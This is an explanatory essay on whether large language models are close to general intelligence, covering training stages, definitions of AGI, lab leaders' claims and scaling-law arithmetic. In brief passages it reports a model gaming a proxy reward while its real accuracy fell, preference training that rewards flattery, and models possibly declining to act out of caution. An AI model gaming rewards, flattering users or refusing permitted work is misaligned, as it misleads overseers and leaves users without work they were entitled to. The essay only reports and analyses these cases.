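# Are language models nearly intelligent and in need only of tuning? The debate over whether current scaling suffices

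## The claim and how language models are built

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. Developers then train them further to answer questions, reason and operate software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers and researchers disagree about how much these systems still lack. Some think they already have most of what general intelligence needs, and that larger training runs, more practice and better surrounding software will supply the rest. Others think models still fail at basic tasks, such as doing exactly what a request says, and that at least one of these failures will remain without a new method.

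Both camps can point to recent results. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude, Anthropic's model. The hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct a day later. According to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge pointed an internal version of Claude towards a promising approach, and the model then made advances beyond his own command of the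 mathematics.

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) added instructions such as "Answer using exactly eight words" to 100 short questions, with targets of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and collected three answers to each from every model. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, hit the target 49.5% of the time on average. They were usually close, with a mean error of 0.71 words.

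This comparison is not quite fair, because Alpöge's Claude was not among the eleven, several of the eleven are small and cheap, and GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off. A single model gives a cleaner contrast. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. In *LifeVal*, OpenAI researchers Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026) also gave it 169 everyday errands, such as managing finances or finding childcare. They found that "required action not completed" was a more common kind of failure with Astra than with earlier models, and that models often missed key information in the user's past conversations. They connect the uncompleted actions with alignment and with limits on when the model will act, so some of these failures may reflect caution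 rather than inability.

The complaint continued with that release's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In a review of the model, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judges that it solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. His judgment relies on user reports, and he also quotes a benchmark on which the model's alignment score was four times the previous best.

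### From text to a trained model

Before a language model processes text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model receives these numbers rather than letters. This can't be the only reason models miscount letters, though people often blame it. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes a task of writing without a forbidden letter. It lists 566 genuine violations for DeepSeek V4 Pro and only 8 for GPT-5.5 (plus 50 cases in which GPT-5.5 called the task infeasible), although both models work on tokens.

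Given a run of tokens, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares this forecast with the token that actually came next and computes a loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. Giving the right token a probability of 25% produces a loss of 1.39 for that token, while 50% produces a loss of 0.69. An optimiser then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats over an enormous body of text. This first and broadest stage of training is called pretraining. To produce text, the finished network picks a token using its predicted probabilities, appends it to the text and predicts again.

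The result is a base model, and it makes a poor assistant. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training small models, gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France. It may well reply by asking for the capital of Germany, because one quiz question tends to follow another in its training text. Post-training is everything developers do to the weights after this point, and it usually has three parts.

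In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses. The loss is the same as before, applied to the demonstrated answers. In one of Verma's runs, it fell from 1.286 to 0.307 in 313 steps, so the typical probability on the demonstrated token rose from about 28% to about 74%. The model learns the form of a good answer this way, but it doesn't learn when that form is wrong. Verma trained a model on traces in which people searched, found the results inadequate and searched again. On a real question, the model searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway.

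To train a model on human preferences, people compare pairs of its answers and mark the better one. In the usual version, a second, smaller network learns to predict their choices, and developers use its scores to train the main model. This method made assistants helpful and polite, but it also rewards whatever impresses the people comparing the answers, including padding and flattery.

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model makes several complete attempts at a task, a program scores each one (by checking whether the tests pass or the number matches, for example), and the update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. This stage isn't limited to matching a demonstrator, as imitation is, but it needs attempts that differ in quality. Before any fine-tuning, every search query from Verma's agent was malformed, so every attempt scored the same and there was nothing to reinforce.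 Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples fixed that without any change to the reward.

The stages can also alternate: DeepSeek-R1, the model that made this kind of training famous, went through imitation, reinforcement, imitation and reinforcement again.

The two camps disagree, among other things, about what the last stage adds. Verma found that it raised accuracy on the first attempt by about two points but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by about three. Training had made the model choose its best approach more often without giving it any new ones. Verma used small models on one to eight processors, so this is weak evidence about a laboratory that spends vastly more on this stage. A second result from the book probably applies better to such a laboratory, because it concerns the reward rather than the size of the model. In one run, the model learned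 to satisfy the stand-in for the goal that the program was checking, and the training score held at 0.50 while real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Two more things affect what a user sees without changing the weights. One is the amount of compute used while answering. The model can write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning first, or make many attempts and keep the best. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conversations with up to three format requirements. Qwen3.5 27B, an open-weight model, met every requirement in 37.6% of tasks with reasoning on, up from 22.3% with it off. The best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning on, reached 48.4%.

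The other is the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A harness can open a browser, run code, store notes and restart the model after an error. Published results often mix the effects of the two. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra together with an update to Codex, one of its harnesses, and reports that the pair finished web tasks 1.9 times as fast as the existing GPT-5.6 Sol setup. That figure doesn't separate the model's share of the gain from the harness's.

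### Which steps are scaling and which are tuning

Scaling means using known methods with more compute, more data or larger models. Tuning, which overlaps with scaling, means in this debate improving a model through post-training, prompts, tools and surrounding software, without a new learning method.

| Step | What it changes | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on more text with a larger network | Weights | Scaling |
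| Example answers and human preferences | Weights | Tuning |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Weights | Tuning; also scaling when a laboratory multiplies the compute |
| Longer reasoning or more attempts per answer | Nothing in the weights | Scaling |
| Prompts, tools, memory, harness | Nothing in the weights | Tuning |

Most of the confusion comes from whether "scaling" includes reinforcement learning. Someone who says "scaling has stalled" and someone who replies "scaling works" can both be right if the first means pretraining alone and the second has reinforcement learning in mind.

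### Three claims that people run together

"LLMs are nearly there" can mean at least three things. The *closeness claim* is that today's models are already near human intelligence. The *scale-alone claim* is that more compute and data would be enough to close any remaining gap. The *scale-plus-tuning claim* is that scale would be enough when combined with post-training and a good harness. Anyone who accepts the scale-alone claim should also accept the scale-plus-tuning claim, since tuning would then be optional. The closeness claim neither implies nor follows from either of the other two.

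Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. In an interview that April, he had named problems that researchers still had to solve, including learning from new experience after training, memory and consistency. He is betting that these problems will be solved in time, but his forecast does not commit him to the view that scaling will solve them.

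Conversely, a person can consistently think that present models fall far short of people and that another decade of the same growth would get them there. An essay by Tim Genewein, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives figures that could support this view. According to a summary by the Russian technology site iXBT, *Что будет после AGI* (2026), intellectual work that costs a billion dollars in compute today might cost a thousand dollars in ten years if the trend holds. Genewein does not claim that scale alone is enough, because he sees no guarantee that scaling produces every ability that intelligence requires.

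*The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm*, a commentator's essay published by The Algorithmic Bridge in November 2026, makes a strong version of the claim that scale alone is enough. It credits scale as the main reason for each advance from GPT-2 to GPT-6 and appeals to the "Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton's 2019 observation that general methods which exploit computation end up beating methods built on human expertise. But OpenAI credits Astra to a combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work. And by Genewein's figures, better training algorithms alone multiplied efficiency three to six times a year over the past decade, so part of what people call scale was better technique. Sutton's lesson is also compatible with a method still being missing, since the missing one might be another general method that improves with compute.

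### What would count as AGI

The claim that language models are close to AGI depends on what AGI means. The loosest common definition is a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" isn't a well-defined property, because people differ enormously and nobody has settled which tasks count, how to combine abilities into an overall measure, or what resources people and machines may each use. Commercial interest makes agreement harder still. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that many definitions come from AI companies and are entangled with what each company's own product does best.

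*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AGI is AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores models on ten broad abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a weight of 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning new information. Because the weights are equal, a model with full marks on the other nine abilities and zero on that one would score 90%, short of AGI.

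A second sense requires only generality. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because predicting text requires broad knowledge of the world and so opens up an unlimited range of tasks. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* explains that this view treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were general but barely articulate. Sceptics deny that language models are even general. In January 2025 Mind Matters' *AGI Is Not Already Here. LLMs Are Still Not Even Intelligent* described giving OpenAI's o1 the Monty Hall puzzle with two doors instead of three. The host shows a goat behind the other door, so the car must be behind the player's own, yet o1 gave the three-door answer, that switching wins with probability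 2/3. The objection is that a general system should notice when a familiar problem has changed, and it doesn't depend on o1, which has long been superseded.

The third sense concerns learning. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts AI researcher François Chollet's argument that benchmarks measure skill, and enough training data can produce skill without any general ability to reason. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers Musser interviewed, holds a similar standard. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less and would learn better.

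Whether GPT-5 was AGI depends on which of the three senses is used. In the generality sense it was, as were its predecessors. In the well-educated-adult sense it was a little over halfway there. In the learning sense neither answer settles the question, because what matters is how much data and practice each of its skills took. Even people who use a current model daily run into this ambiguity. Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. If the standard is matching a capable person at intellectual work, Goertzel comes close to conceding in the first half of that remark that Astra meets it.

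### The two views

Prominent people at the leading laboratories hold the *engineering view* that scaling and tuning known methods will close the remaining gaps. In the strongest form of this view, every gap has an ordinary cause: too few examples in the training data, no reward that separated success from failure, too little compute, or a harness without the memory or tools the task needed. Developers know how to work on each of these. Someone can hold this view without believing that present models are already AGI, or that the work will be quick or cheap.

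The *new-method view* is that at least one remaining gap needs a method nobody has yet found. Proponents of its strongest form accept the Riemann proof, the rising scores and even that tuning will close most gaps. They argue that more of the same training will not produce some necessary ability, perhaps lasting learning after training ends or following instructions every time, and that each round of tuning only moves the failure to cases the training did not cover. According to iXBT's account of Genewein's essay, researchers have reached no consensus on this point for continual learning, models of the world, decision-making or the creation of new concepts.

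The two views need different evidence. The engineering view is a claim about every gap, so closing one gap supports it for that gap only. The new-method view needs only one gap that known methods cannot close, but an open gap does not prove it, since perhaps nobody has tried very hard to close it. What counts as new also changes over time. Everyone now counts reinforcement learning on checkable tasks as a known method, but a few years ago it would have been a fair candidate for the missing one. Someone who said then that language models needed something beyond imitation and human preferences could claim today to have been right.

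## What makes a gap an engineering problem

Several people at AI companies have publicly claimed that little separates language models from AGI. They disagree about what is left, and some allow that more invention may be needed than their best-known statements suggest.

### Who has said that little remains

Conjecture, an AI safety company whose founders include Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, made the boldest of these claims in *AGI in sight*, a warning about the danger published in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT came out. The company wrote that it could think of no obstacle it expected to last more than six months "after efforts are invested to take it down".

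As evidence, Conjecture listed obstacles the field had overcome in the previous five years, citing game-playing agents, image generators, speech recognition and robots, among others. Most of those systems weren't language models, and researchers built them using various methods. So Conjecture expected the field to get past each obstacle by some method, which is a weaker claim than that scaling and tuning will be enough. The company also wrote that nobody knew how to make language models truthful, and that fine-tuning had left them inconsistent and often unhelpful. It treated those failures as safety problems. A model that ignores half of a request arguably fails at both safety and ability, so it's unclear which of Conjecture's two expectations applies.

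In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called a related idea "unhobbling". He argued that a trained model has more ability than its users can get out of it, and that letting it reason at length, use tools and keep more context removes a handicap. The gains, he wrote, can be as large as those from a better model.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a January 2025 blog post, *Reflections*, that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". According to Time, OpenAI has traditionally defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Altman didn't list the steps, and a company that knows how to build something can still need years of research to do it. Al-Sibai, in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*,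 points out that the claim suited a company that constantly needs money and computing power.

In spring 2026, Kantrowitz asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whether AGI had arrived, and Brockman answered that he was "basically like 70-80% there" (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). The figure didn't come from a test, and he admitted that drawing the line was more a matter of feel than of science. By AGI he meant AI that could do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer, and he conceded that models still struggled with some very basic tasks. He was more certain that text models would lead to AGI, and said the debate over how far they could go was over. In his experience, almost any mathematically sound idea now gets good results, and ideas differ in how much engineering and compute they need. But he also said about two years of research had gone into OpenAI's next base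 model, and he expected more research to come.

On 22 November 2026, two days after the release of the Riemann proof, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that the remaining gaps were "no longer intelligence; they are domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". By "plumbing" he presumably meant the connections between a model and the data, tools and permissions that a job requires. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Wang also found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint.

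### The argument, premise by premise

None of these people sets out the whole argument, but together they suggest four premises:

1. Models already match experts on many tasks that take intelligence.
2. Earlier gaps closed under the methods that developers use now.
3. The remaining gaps are of the same kind as the ones that closed.
4. Developers have the means to close them.

Wang comes closest to stating the full argument, in a post that *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes at length. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 began solving the hardest problems on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Wang thinks those problems demand far more intellect than most engineers or businesspeople need at work. Models still couldn't do those people's jobs, so he infers that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Meta’s AI chief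 talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*). Two years of work on knowledge, context and practical execution then produced useful coding, cybersecurity and office assistants. He argues that proving the Riemann hypothesis takes more intellect than AI research does, so the same kind of work should now make models better than people in AI research and nearly every other field.

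Few people now dispute that models match experts in mathematics and programming, but this may not mean much for other work. In *Sutton's Big World Hypothesis*, a post on a personal blog, yifank recalls that people were just as rattled when programs surpassed the best chess and Go players, who were very clever people. Those programs could do nothing else. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since a single language model can prove theorems, write software and draft contracts. It still counts against Wang's inference, which ranks tasks by how much intellect they demand of a person, because the order of difficulty needn't be the same for a model.

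The models may also not have done the matching alone. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies in recent mathematical and scientific results. These results are therefore good evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but somewhat weaker evidence of what the model can do by itself.

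**Earlier gaps closed under the same methods.** The gaps certainly closed, as an example from mathematics shows. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Willison (2025), listed what he saw as the obstacles to AI doing high-quality autonomous research in mathematics: long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He thought it obvious that no AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, though he said some of the obstacles might be overcome soon. Sixteen months later Alpöge and Claude had a proof. Because Alpöge took part, the proof doesn't show that AI can do such research autonomously, but several of the obstacles Litt listed must have shrunk a lot.

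It is harder to establish whether the methods were the same, because the leading laboratories publish little about how they train their models. An outsider who sees a gap close can't tell whether the laboratory used more of an old method or a new one. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* raises a further doubt about Mythos, the Anthropic model that became known for finding security holes in software. Few people had ever spent serious resources looking for such holes, so the model's gain in intelligence can't be separated from the effect of Anthropic's money, talent and compute on a neglected problem. People who hold the engineering view can accept this, since they expect money and effort to close gaps. But money spent on one neglected problem does nothing to solve the next one, so the result is weaker evidence of general ability than it seems.

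A gap is an engineering problem only if developers have the means to close it, and they may not. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI didn't have enough compute even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. The company had dropped video generation partly for that reason. Money isn't enough either. Lichtenberg puts Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 at $135 billion to $145 billion, but according to Hindustan Times, its models trail those of its rivals.

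Brockman answers that the gains from each stage of training multiply. A better base model makes fewer mistakes when it practises, so every later stage takes fewer resources. That is a good reason to expect a given fix to get easier. It doesn't help with a gap that nobody knows how to fix, so the argument depends mostly on the remaining premise.

### Are the remaining gaps of the same kind?

The argument that the remaining gaps will close because earlier ones did assumes that they resemble the earlier ones. If they don't, one gap could stay open for decades despite the long record of closed gaps.

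The trouble is that the remaining gaps aren't a random sample. They are what is left after developers closed the ones they could. Suppose a share $q$ of all gaps needs a new method, and that known methods close a share $r$ of the ordinary gaps in each year of serious effort. The probability that a gap needs a new method, if it is still open after $t$ years of effort, is then

$$P = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)(1-r)^t}$$

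With $q$ at 5% and $r$ at 50%, $P$ is about 10% after one year of effort and about 63% after five. These values of $q$ and $r$ are invented, but with other values too, how long people have tried to close a gap can matter more than how many other gaps they have closed.

In 2023, a commenter on the copy of *AGI in sight* on the LessWrong forum reasoned in nearly this way. He saw several large obstacles and couldn't say how long they would take to solve, because he would have expected solutions by 2020 if the world had researchers able to find them. Another commenter, who had worked in AI on and off since 1979, knew of at least one obstacle with no good work towards a solution. He called this weak evidence, because surprising abilities kept emerging and the next generation of models might solve the problem without anyone trying.

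Supporters of the engineering view can fairly reply that many gaps are more recent than they look. Brockman's account of coding is the best example. OpenAI's models had excelled in programming competitions but had no exposure to a real company's code, which is messy and full of interruptions. Around the middle of 2025, OpenAI put a team on the problem. The team collected training data and built practice environments that resembled real work, and by April 2026 Brockman considered OpenAI level with its competitors. Closing the gap had only become worthwhile once models could program at all, so it had not persisted through ten years of failed attempts.

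So the age of a gap should count from when somebody first worked on it seriously, which is often hard to find out. Conjecture's qualification about invested effort has the same weakness, because when an obstacle lasts longer than six months, a defender can always answer that nobody has really tried. That answer has become difficult to give for truthfulness, consistency and following instructions. Conjecture complained of the first two in 2023, and every developer of assistants has had a commercial reason to work on all three since then. All three have improved, but the simple model above doesn't capture this because it treats a gap as either open or closed.

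A more specific reason to think the remaining gaps are different is that current methods need something to score. Brockman says that laboratories became very good at training models on tasks with measurable results, starting with mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. A poem is much harder to grade, so models have had less training of this kind on writing poetry. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". He meant that as a warning, because AI research is mostly testable. But his prediction covers only what can be definitely tested, which may exclude working out what a user wanted or deciding that a task isn't worth doing.

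Brockman expects the boundary to move, since a capable model can grade open-ended work if it has a written list of criteria. This surely works to some extent. But a grader that can't quite recognise a good answer will also reward answers that only resemble one. That could cause the same failure as in Verma's training run, where the model learned to satisfy a proxy for the goal while its real accuracy fell.

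There is some evidence that know-how is not the minor remainder that Wang's list makes it seem. Turing Post, a newsletter, describes ASI-Bench, a set of sixty research projects from eleven sciences. Models received different amounts of help, ranging from the full written procedure, to only the name of the method, to only the goal and the data. Scores fell sharply without the written procedure, and removing the remaining help lowered them only a little further. Most of what models could do on this test therefore depended on somebody else's know-how. The benchmark is older than Wang's post, and newer models may do better without the procedure. But the results suggest that "know-how" can include knowing what to do next, which many people would call intelligence.

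The premise probably holds for gaps that nobody worked on until recently and where a program can grade the results. It is much less certain for old gaps where success is hard to score, and Wang, Brockman and Altman offer little evidence about those.

### A usable definition

Someone who calls a gap "just engineering" should be making a specific claim. A gap counts as an *engineering problem* here if a known method closes it at a cost developers can estimate, and the fix holds on cases outside the training data.

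A method is known if developers have already used it to close some other gap. Without this condition, any discovery would count as engineering once it was made.

The estimate has to come before the work and turn out roughly right. Self-driving cars show why. In 2023, a commenter on *AGI in sight* asked why companies had made so little progress compared with expectations, despite having a clear model of the task and spending billions over a decade. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but companies missed their own target dates by years. An investor who was told in 2016 that the remaining work was "only engineering" could fairly have complained.

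The last condition separates a fix from a patch. One way to express it is a ratio:

$$h = \frac{\text{fall in the failure rate on new cases}}{\text{fall in the failure rate on practised cases}}$$

If a round of training cuts failures from 40% to 10% on the kinds of request the model practised, and from 40% to 35% on other kinds, then $h$, the second improvement divided by the first, is 5/30, or about 0.17. Most of the improvement is then a patch for the practised kinds. If $h$ is near 1, the developers have closed the gap itself. Because $h$ depends on how different the new cases are from the practised ones, anyone who reports it should describe the new cases.

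A gap is a *research problem* if no known method meets these conditions but nothing rules out a method that would. It is a *limit in principle* if there is an argument that no amount of training can close it in a system of a given design. Such an argument applies only to that design, which developers can often change.

By this definition, Brockman's coding example is mostly an engineering problem, because the method existed and the work took less than a year. His evidence that the fix held is his own statement, as OpenAI's president, that people tended to prefer its product when they compared it with others, which is not a measurement. He also said the model was still behind on front-end work, the part of a program that users see, so practice on messy code evidently hadn't closed that gap.

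### Four hard cases

A language model reads tokens, which don't show it the letters in a word such as "strawberry". But it can learn how tokens are spelled from the spelling lessons, rhymes, word games and typing errors in its training text, so counting letters is not beyond it in principle. Once the model writes the word out one letter at a time, each letter is a separate token and easy to count. It can also run a line of code to count them. Both fixes are easy to apply and work for any word the model can spell.

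Letter counting is therefore an engineering problem, which fits the wide difference between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on the forbidden-letter task. But the model also has to notice when its first guess is unreliable and it should slow down. Training it to spell out words whenever someone asks about letters doesn't teach it to do that in general. People who cite "strawberry" as proof of a deep flaw are usually wrong about letter counting, but they may be right that models struggle to recognize when a first guess is unreliable.

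There is a limit in principle on the arithmetic a language model can do in one pass through the network. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, explains that each pass performs a fixed amount of computation, however hard the question is. The network also keeps no working notes from earlier passes except the text itself. If a pass can carry out at most $C$ steps, then one pass can't complete a division that takes more than $C$ steps, and more training won't change that.

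The limit applies to a single pass. A model that writes $k$ tokens of working before it answers has up to about $kC$ steps, and it can keep intermediate results in the text. If the harness also includes a calculator, the arithmetic is exact for numbers of almost any length, including numbers that never appeared in training. The system as a whole can then do arithmetic, even though the network alone still can't, as critics sometimes object. Few people would deny an accountant's competence because she uses a spreadsheet. The model must still recognise that a problem calls for division and enter the right numbers, without help from the calculator.

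A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so by default it forgets every conversation. Developers get around this by having the harness save notes to a file and show them to the model later. Brockman compares using the old ChatGPT, which had no memory, to talking to a stranger.

For facts, notes meet the definition well. The method is known and takes few resources, and it works even for facts that nobody anticipated, provided that the model writes down the useful ones and finds them again. Skills are different, because reading a good page on riding a bicycle doesn't enable someone to ride one. In its discussion of ASI-Bench, Turing Post cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. If models do well with a written procedure and badly without one, notes should work wherever somebody can write the procedure down, but they leave the gap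 open everywhere else. Because "memory" covers both facts and skills, people who hear that the gap in facts has closed may assume that the gap in skills has too.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. It performed much better than earlier models on mathematics and programming, which raises the question of whether this kind of training counts as tuning.

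The case for calling OpenAI's work tuning is that every technique in it already existed. The network was still a language model that predicted the next token. Reinforcement learning had been around for decades, and researchers had known since 2022 that models do better when they write out intermediate steps. OpenAI combined these and used a lot of compute.

However, Altman called reasoning models "the next paradigm" in the same post in which he said he was confident of knowing how to build AGI. Also, although the components were known, nobody had publicly shown before 2024 that this combination would keep improving with more compute, and an outsider in 2022 couldn't have said what it would cost.

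By the definition above, getting models to reason at length was a research problem in 2022. It had become an engineering problem by early 2025, when DeepSeek published a working recipe for R1 and others could copy it. Because the label can change over time, any claim that a gap is "only engineering" should include a date.

This affects the record of closed gaps that the engineering view relies on. Wang starts his induction with o3, a reasoning model. If that step took a new method, the record shows gaps closing while new methods arrived, so it can't show that the old ones were enough. It fits much better with the looser claim that researchers will keep finding what they need within a few years by recombining familiar parts around a language model. Brockman's remarks about research suggest that he holds something like this looser claim, and Conjecture's six months also allowed for it. The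 same episode counts against the expectation that the missing method would replace language models, since this one runs on top of them.

### Does an endless list of fixes count as tuning?

In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded Google Brain, describes a process much less tidy than "scaling" suggests. He says laboratories have used up nearly all the open text on the web, and progress has since become piecemeal. To teach a model a corner of medicine or a particular programming language, developers find or generate data for that field, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To teach it to operate a web browser, they build many simulated environments where it practises a narrow set of tasks. A person learns from far less text and practice, yet can do a far wider range of things. Ng suspects the difference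 comes from continuous learning from feedback, better handling of images and other mechanisms that nobody yet understands.

Ng wrote this before the releases of autumn 2026, so his examples of failure, such as unreliable use of simple websites, may be out of date. His description of the work is harder to dismiss, because Brockman, who is far more optimistic, describes OpenAI's progress in coding in much the same way.

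Each item on such a list can be an engineering problem by the definition above without the whole list being one. Suppose we rank every kind of task by how often people need it, and the share of need at rank $i$ falls in proportion to $i^{-a}$, with $a$ above 1. If developers fix the $n$ most common kinds and nothing carries over to the others, the share of need still uncovered shrinks roughly as $n^{-(a-1)}$. Halving what remains then takes twice as many fixes in total when $a$ is 2, four times as many when $a$ is 1.5, and about a thousand times as many when $a$ is 1.1. When rare tasks are that numerous, developers could know what each fix would require and still lack the resources to finish the list.

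Fixing gaps one at a time could still work in either of two cases. The first is that training on one kind of task also improves performance on similar tasks. Ng grants that models generalise to a limited degree, and he expects this, together with steady piecemeal work, to keep progress rapid even without a breakthrough. He still rejects the idea that language models will lead to AGI within a few years. The second is that models take over collecting data and building environments, which would make even a very long list of fixes feasible. Wang predicts roughly this when he says models will automate AI research.

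The two routes would lead to different systems. If fixes carry over widely enough, the model would learn a new job from modest practice, as a person does. Automated patching could produce a model just as useful on every task anyone had thought to list, but it would still need another round of training for the next one. This second model might score nearly as well as the first by the well-educated-adult standard of AGI, but by Chollet's or Bach's standard it would still lack the most important ability, which is learning new work from modest practice.

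## Whether more compute and data still buy ability

Patching skills one at a time would matter much less if extra compute and data improved all of them at once. People who expect this cite scaling laws, which are equations that describe how a language model's loss falls smoothly as the network and its training text grow. Researchers have found this pattern since about 2020.

### What a scaling law predicts

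The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). It goes by the name of Chinchilla, a model the team built to test its conclusions:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss on text the model hasn't seen, $N$ is the number of weights in the network and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose next. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite network and finite text. $A$ and $B$ set their size, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. The team's published values were $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$.

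Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those numbers, the formula gives penalties of 0.083 and 0.163, so the part of the loss that developers can still reduce is about 0.247 and the total loss is about 1.94. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so multiplying both the weights and the tokens by ten requires a hundred times the compute. The first penalty then shrinks by a factor of $10^{0.34}$, or about 2.2, and the second by $10^{0.28}$, or about 1.9. The reducible part falls to 0.124, almost exactly half its previous value.

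The total loss only falls from 1.94 to 1.81, so the typical probability the model gives to the right token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%. Another hundredfold increase in compute would again halve the part of the loss that scaling can still remove, so each step takes a hundred times as much compute as the last and removes half as much loss. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the value of a small fall in loss, which the formula does not measure.

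The constants are also less certain than they looked. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, reconstructed the data from one of the original figures and refitted the equation, getting $E=1.82$, $A=482$, $B=2085$, $\alpha=0.35$ and $\beta=0.37$. They also showed that the original error bars were implausibly narrow, because that precision would have required over 600,000 training runs. With the new values, the same hundredfold increase cuts the reducible loss by about 56%.

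The correction matters more when text runs short. If the network grew without limit but the text stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens, about two thirds of Chinchilla's reducible loss would remain under the original constants, and about half under the corrected ones. With either set of constants, a developer who runs out of text can't make up for it with a bigger network.

### Why a lower loss doesn't reveal which abilities appear

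The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any skill people care about. Suppose a skill affects one token in 10,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens by 2. The average falls by only 0.0002, too little to notice on a chart, even if the skill determines whether a proof is valid. A model can also lower its loss by getting better at predicting boilerplate.

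Someone who appeals to scaling laws therefore needs a second premise, that every missing ability helps to predict text. A decent argument for this is that once a model has learned the easy regularities, its remaining errors are on tokens that take understanding to predict, such as the last line of a calculation, so it has to learn the calculation to improve further. The argument is weaker for abilities that leave few traces in text. It is weakest for the ability to keep learning after training ends, because a network can predict a fixed collection of text very well without changing its weights again.

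### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports how well the company's base models, from GPT-3.5 onward, predict text. Laboratories normally keep these results secret. Pachocki argues that the models' intelligence comes mostly from pretraining, and that the many other techniques mainly harness it.

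Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $e^{L}$. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss. The test material is a fixed snapshot of company code that the models hadn't trained on, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Code is more predictable than prose, so these numbers aren't comparable with Chinchilla's.

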